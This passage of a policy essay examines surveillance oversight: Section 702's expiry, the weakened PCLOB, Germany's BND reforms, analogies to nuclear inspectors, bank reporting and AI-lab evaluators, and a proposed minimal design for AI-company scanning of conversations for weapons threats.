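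Courts disagree about whether searching Section 702 data for Americans' messages requires a warrant. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 New York ruling that support a warrant requirement, and notes that the secret court overseeing Section 702 has rejected one. Supporters of Section 702 say that more than 60 per cent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. That is a good argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but the warrant would apply only to searches for Americans.

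### An oversight board without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose 2014 reports helped show which NSA programmes worked, is meant to have five members from both parties. In January 2025 President Trump removed two Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, as the Democratic chair was due to leave, which left one Republican. The Record reported that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

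A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful, but the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In 2026 the Supreme Court found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the appeals court in November to protect the board.

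The board's staff wrote PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which came out in April, days before Congress was due to vote on the law. Civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, but a supporter of the programme said in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) that it made a strong case for renewal. The staff may well be right about the programme, but a weakened oversight body can help a surveillance agency more than an abolished one, because its approval still carries its earlier reputation.

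### The law expired and the collection continued

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 it extended the law twice for short periods, the second time by 261 votes to 111 in the House, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Senate had declined to take up a three-year renewal that added criminal penalties for abuse but no warrant requirement.

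A longer deal seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for using his post to attack the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Michigan Public (2026) reported that even the Democrats closest to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law. It expired on 12 June.

This is the best evidence for expiry dates. Lawmakers who had accepted the programme under other officials used the expiry date to withdraw their consent when they distrusted the person taking charge.

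The collection did not stop, though, because the secret court had approved a year of surveillance in March and the law lets existing orders run to their end. The agencies can therefore continue until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). But six days before the law expired, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap.

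*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew Section 702 of FISA before the new Congress takes office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put the renewal in the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups objected and called for a warrant or other court order to be required before anyone searches Americans' messages. One of them, EFF (2026), had made the same demand in June. As of 18 November, Congress had not settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

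Congress is debating this without the court's latest ruling, issued in March. The government had to release it within 180 days, by 13 September, but did not. A senator says the court "found major compliance problems". The privacy group EPIC requested the ruling in October, was promised a quick answer, heard nothing more and sued on 24 November (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

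The NSA's surveillance continued after the board lost its quorum, after the law expired and after the publication deadline passed. None of these safeguard failures obliged the agency to stop collecting.

### What a constitutional court changed in Germany

In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the law under which the foreign intelligence service, the BND, monitored foreigners abroad. Journalists and Reporters Without Borders had brought the case. The court held that the constitutional right to private communication protects foreigners outside Germany, which the government had disputed. The judges accepted that the BND could monitor communications without suspicion, but only for limited purposes, with independent review and protection for journalists' sources. They gave parliament until the end of 2021 to write a new law.

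Parliament created an Independent Control Council, whose judicial members, mostly former federal judges, review important measures before they begin. A parliamentary committee elects them, so the chancellor cannot simply dismiss them as the US president dismissed LeBlanc and Felten. The new law also limited the BND's monitoring to 30 per cent of the capacity of the world's telecommunications networks, which is so high that it barely restrains the agency.

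The court could force these changes because it was independent and the government obeyed it. Hungary's government did not obey the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) that the country's secret surveillance law violated the right to private life, partly because a minister approved the surveillance instead of a judge. The government had still not changed the law five years later, when journalists revealed that Pegasus spyware had targeted Hungarian reporters.

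### Inspectors, banks and evaluators

Other fields have already had to let outsiders check something secret.

| Overseer | What it can publish | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | General conclusions, with most details kept for its member states | The inspected country, by expelling inspectors |
| Financial-intelligence units | Totals and trends, but not individual reports | The national government or legislature |
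| METR, at Anthropic | Its own reports, minus narrow redactions that Anthropic may require | Anthropic, by ending the access |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Their own reports, though OpenAI may redact confidential material and ask for delays | OpenAI, by ending the agreements |

Nuclear inspectors check that countries have not diverted material to weapons, but they cannot force their way in. North Korea expelled them in December 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, every other government could infer from the expulsion that North Korea was probably diverting material, and providing such warning is a large part of what inspection is for. *Security without Dystopia* also cites agreements between Washington and Moscow that allowed limited flights over military sites and visits to missile factories. Each side accepted these because it wanted to see the other's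 weapons, but a government gains nothing comparable by letting its own citizens inspect its surveillance.

Financial-intelligence units are the closest model for reports about AI users. Banks report suspicious transactions to them, and in some countries the unit is separate from the police and passes on only the cases that seem worth investigating. This separation would have prevented much of the trouble at the FBI, whose investigators could search the database directly.

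The American version is a warning in other respects. Banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, found that a median of about 4 per cent led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks may not tell customers about a report, so an innocent customer can't contest it. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, set in the early 1970s, stayed the same for half a century, so inflation extended the requirement to sums worth less and less in real terms without Congress having to vote for it.

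AI companies began a different experiment in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

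Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and the bank can't send them away, but most of what they find stays confidential. METR can speak publicly but has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. An auditor of AI monitoring would need both the examiners' right of access and METR's right to publish.

### When one government can disable everything

Adding more safeguards helps less if one government could disable them all. Suppose a system has five, and each has a one in five chance of failing in a given decade. If the failures were independent, the chance of all five failing would be about one in 3,000 (0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.00032). But one government with a loyal majority could lengthen the list of threats, add exceptions, dismiss the auditors, delay the statistics and renew the law. If there were a one in ten chance of a government doing this in that decade, the chance of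 all five failing would also be about one in ten.

Having different people control the safeguards matters more than having many safeguards. A company's veto is no substitute for this divided control, as Anthropic's dispute with the defence department showed.

*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post by an OpenAI employee on Windows on Theory, argues more hopefully that a company's safeguards need not be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it happens on a mass scale. A search of 300 million people is harder to hide than a search of 300, but a captured system needs only a short list of opponents to do serious harm, as the bank depositors in Henan discovered. The post concedes that secrecy makes abuse much harder to detect, and that the public might never have heard of the NSA's overreach without Snowden.

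The American record suggests a partial remedy: make the surveillance stop when a safeguard fails, so that the agencies have a reason to want a working oversight board. But opponents could then shut the system down by blocking appointments, and an attacker might strike during the gap. In the invented figures, surveillance lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points, so a three-month shutdown every year would add back 0.1 points. Assuming catastrophe and permanent tyranny are equally bad, the rule would be worth having if it cut the yearly 0.3 per cent chance of capture by at least a third. A government determined to ignore the law could ignore this rule too, but it would have to do so openly.

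### Is "no system" the right comparison?

Defenders of a legal framework reply that critics compare it with a world without monitoring, which doesn't exist. AI companies already report users to the police under criteria they write themselves, and federal agencies already buy data in bulk. De Mello Barreto adds that informal pressure can fill the gaps in the law, citing Mark Zuckerberg, who said he regretted giving in when officials wanted Meta to remove posts during the pandemic.

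This is a strong reason to regulate the monitoring that companies already do, but it doesn't justify giving the state a new ability to monitor, and a single bill may include both. Section 702 replaced warrantless surveillance that President Bush ordered after 2001, adding court oversight and protections that Americans had lacked. The number of targets then grew nearly fourfold in 12 years. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues for repairing an existing law instead, by extending the Privacy Act of 1974 to more of the data the government uses and adding independent oversight.

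### A minimal design

A defensible system would be small, and most of it would limit monitoring that already happens.

- The law would name a few threats, such as biological and chemical weapons capable of mass casualties, and lawmakers would have to pass a new law to add another.
- AI companies would keep and scan the conversations on their own services. The government would have no copy, and nobody would install scanners on people's devices.
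- Companies would delete conversations collected for this purpose within a few months unless a reviewer had confirmed a flag or a judge had ordered them kept.
- A small office with its own biologists and chemists, separate from the police, would receive flagged cases without names. The police would need a warrant to learn a name, or a judge's review within three days in an emergency.
- Courts would reject evidence of other crimes found this way, except where someone's life was in immediate danger.
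- Auditors would serve fixed terms, and the courts, the opposition in parliament and a scientific academy would each choose some of them. They could enter without an invitation and publish without permission, apart from details that would help an attacker.
- The office would publish how many conversations the software flagged, how many people staff read about, how many names the police received and how many of those people turned out to be harmless.
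- People whom the police had investigated and cleared would learn of it within a year and receive compensation, even if nobody had broken a rule.
- The authority to scan for the government would end after three years, or sooner if the auditors lost their quorum or the statistics were late. Orders already issued would end with it.
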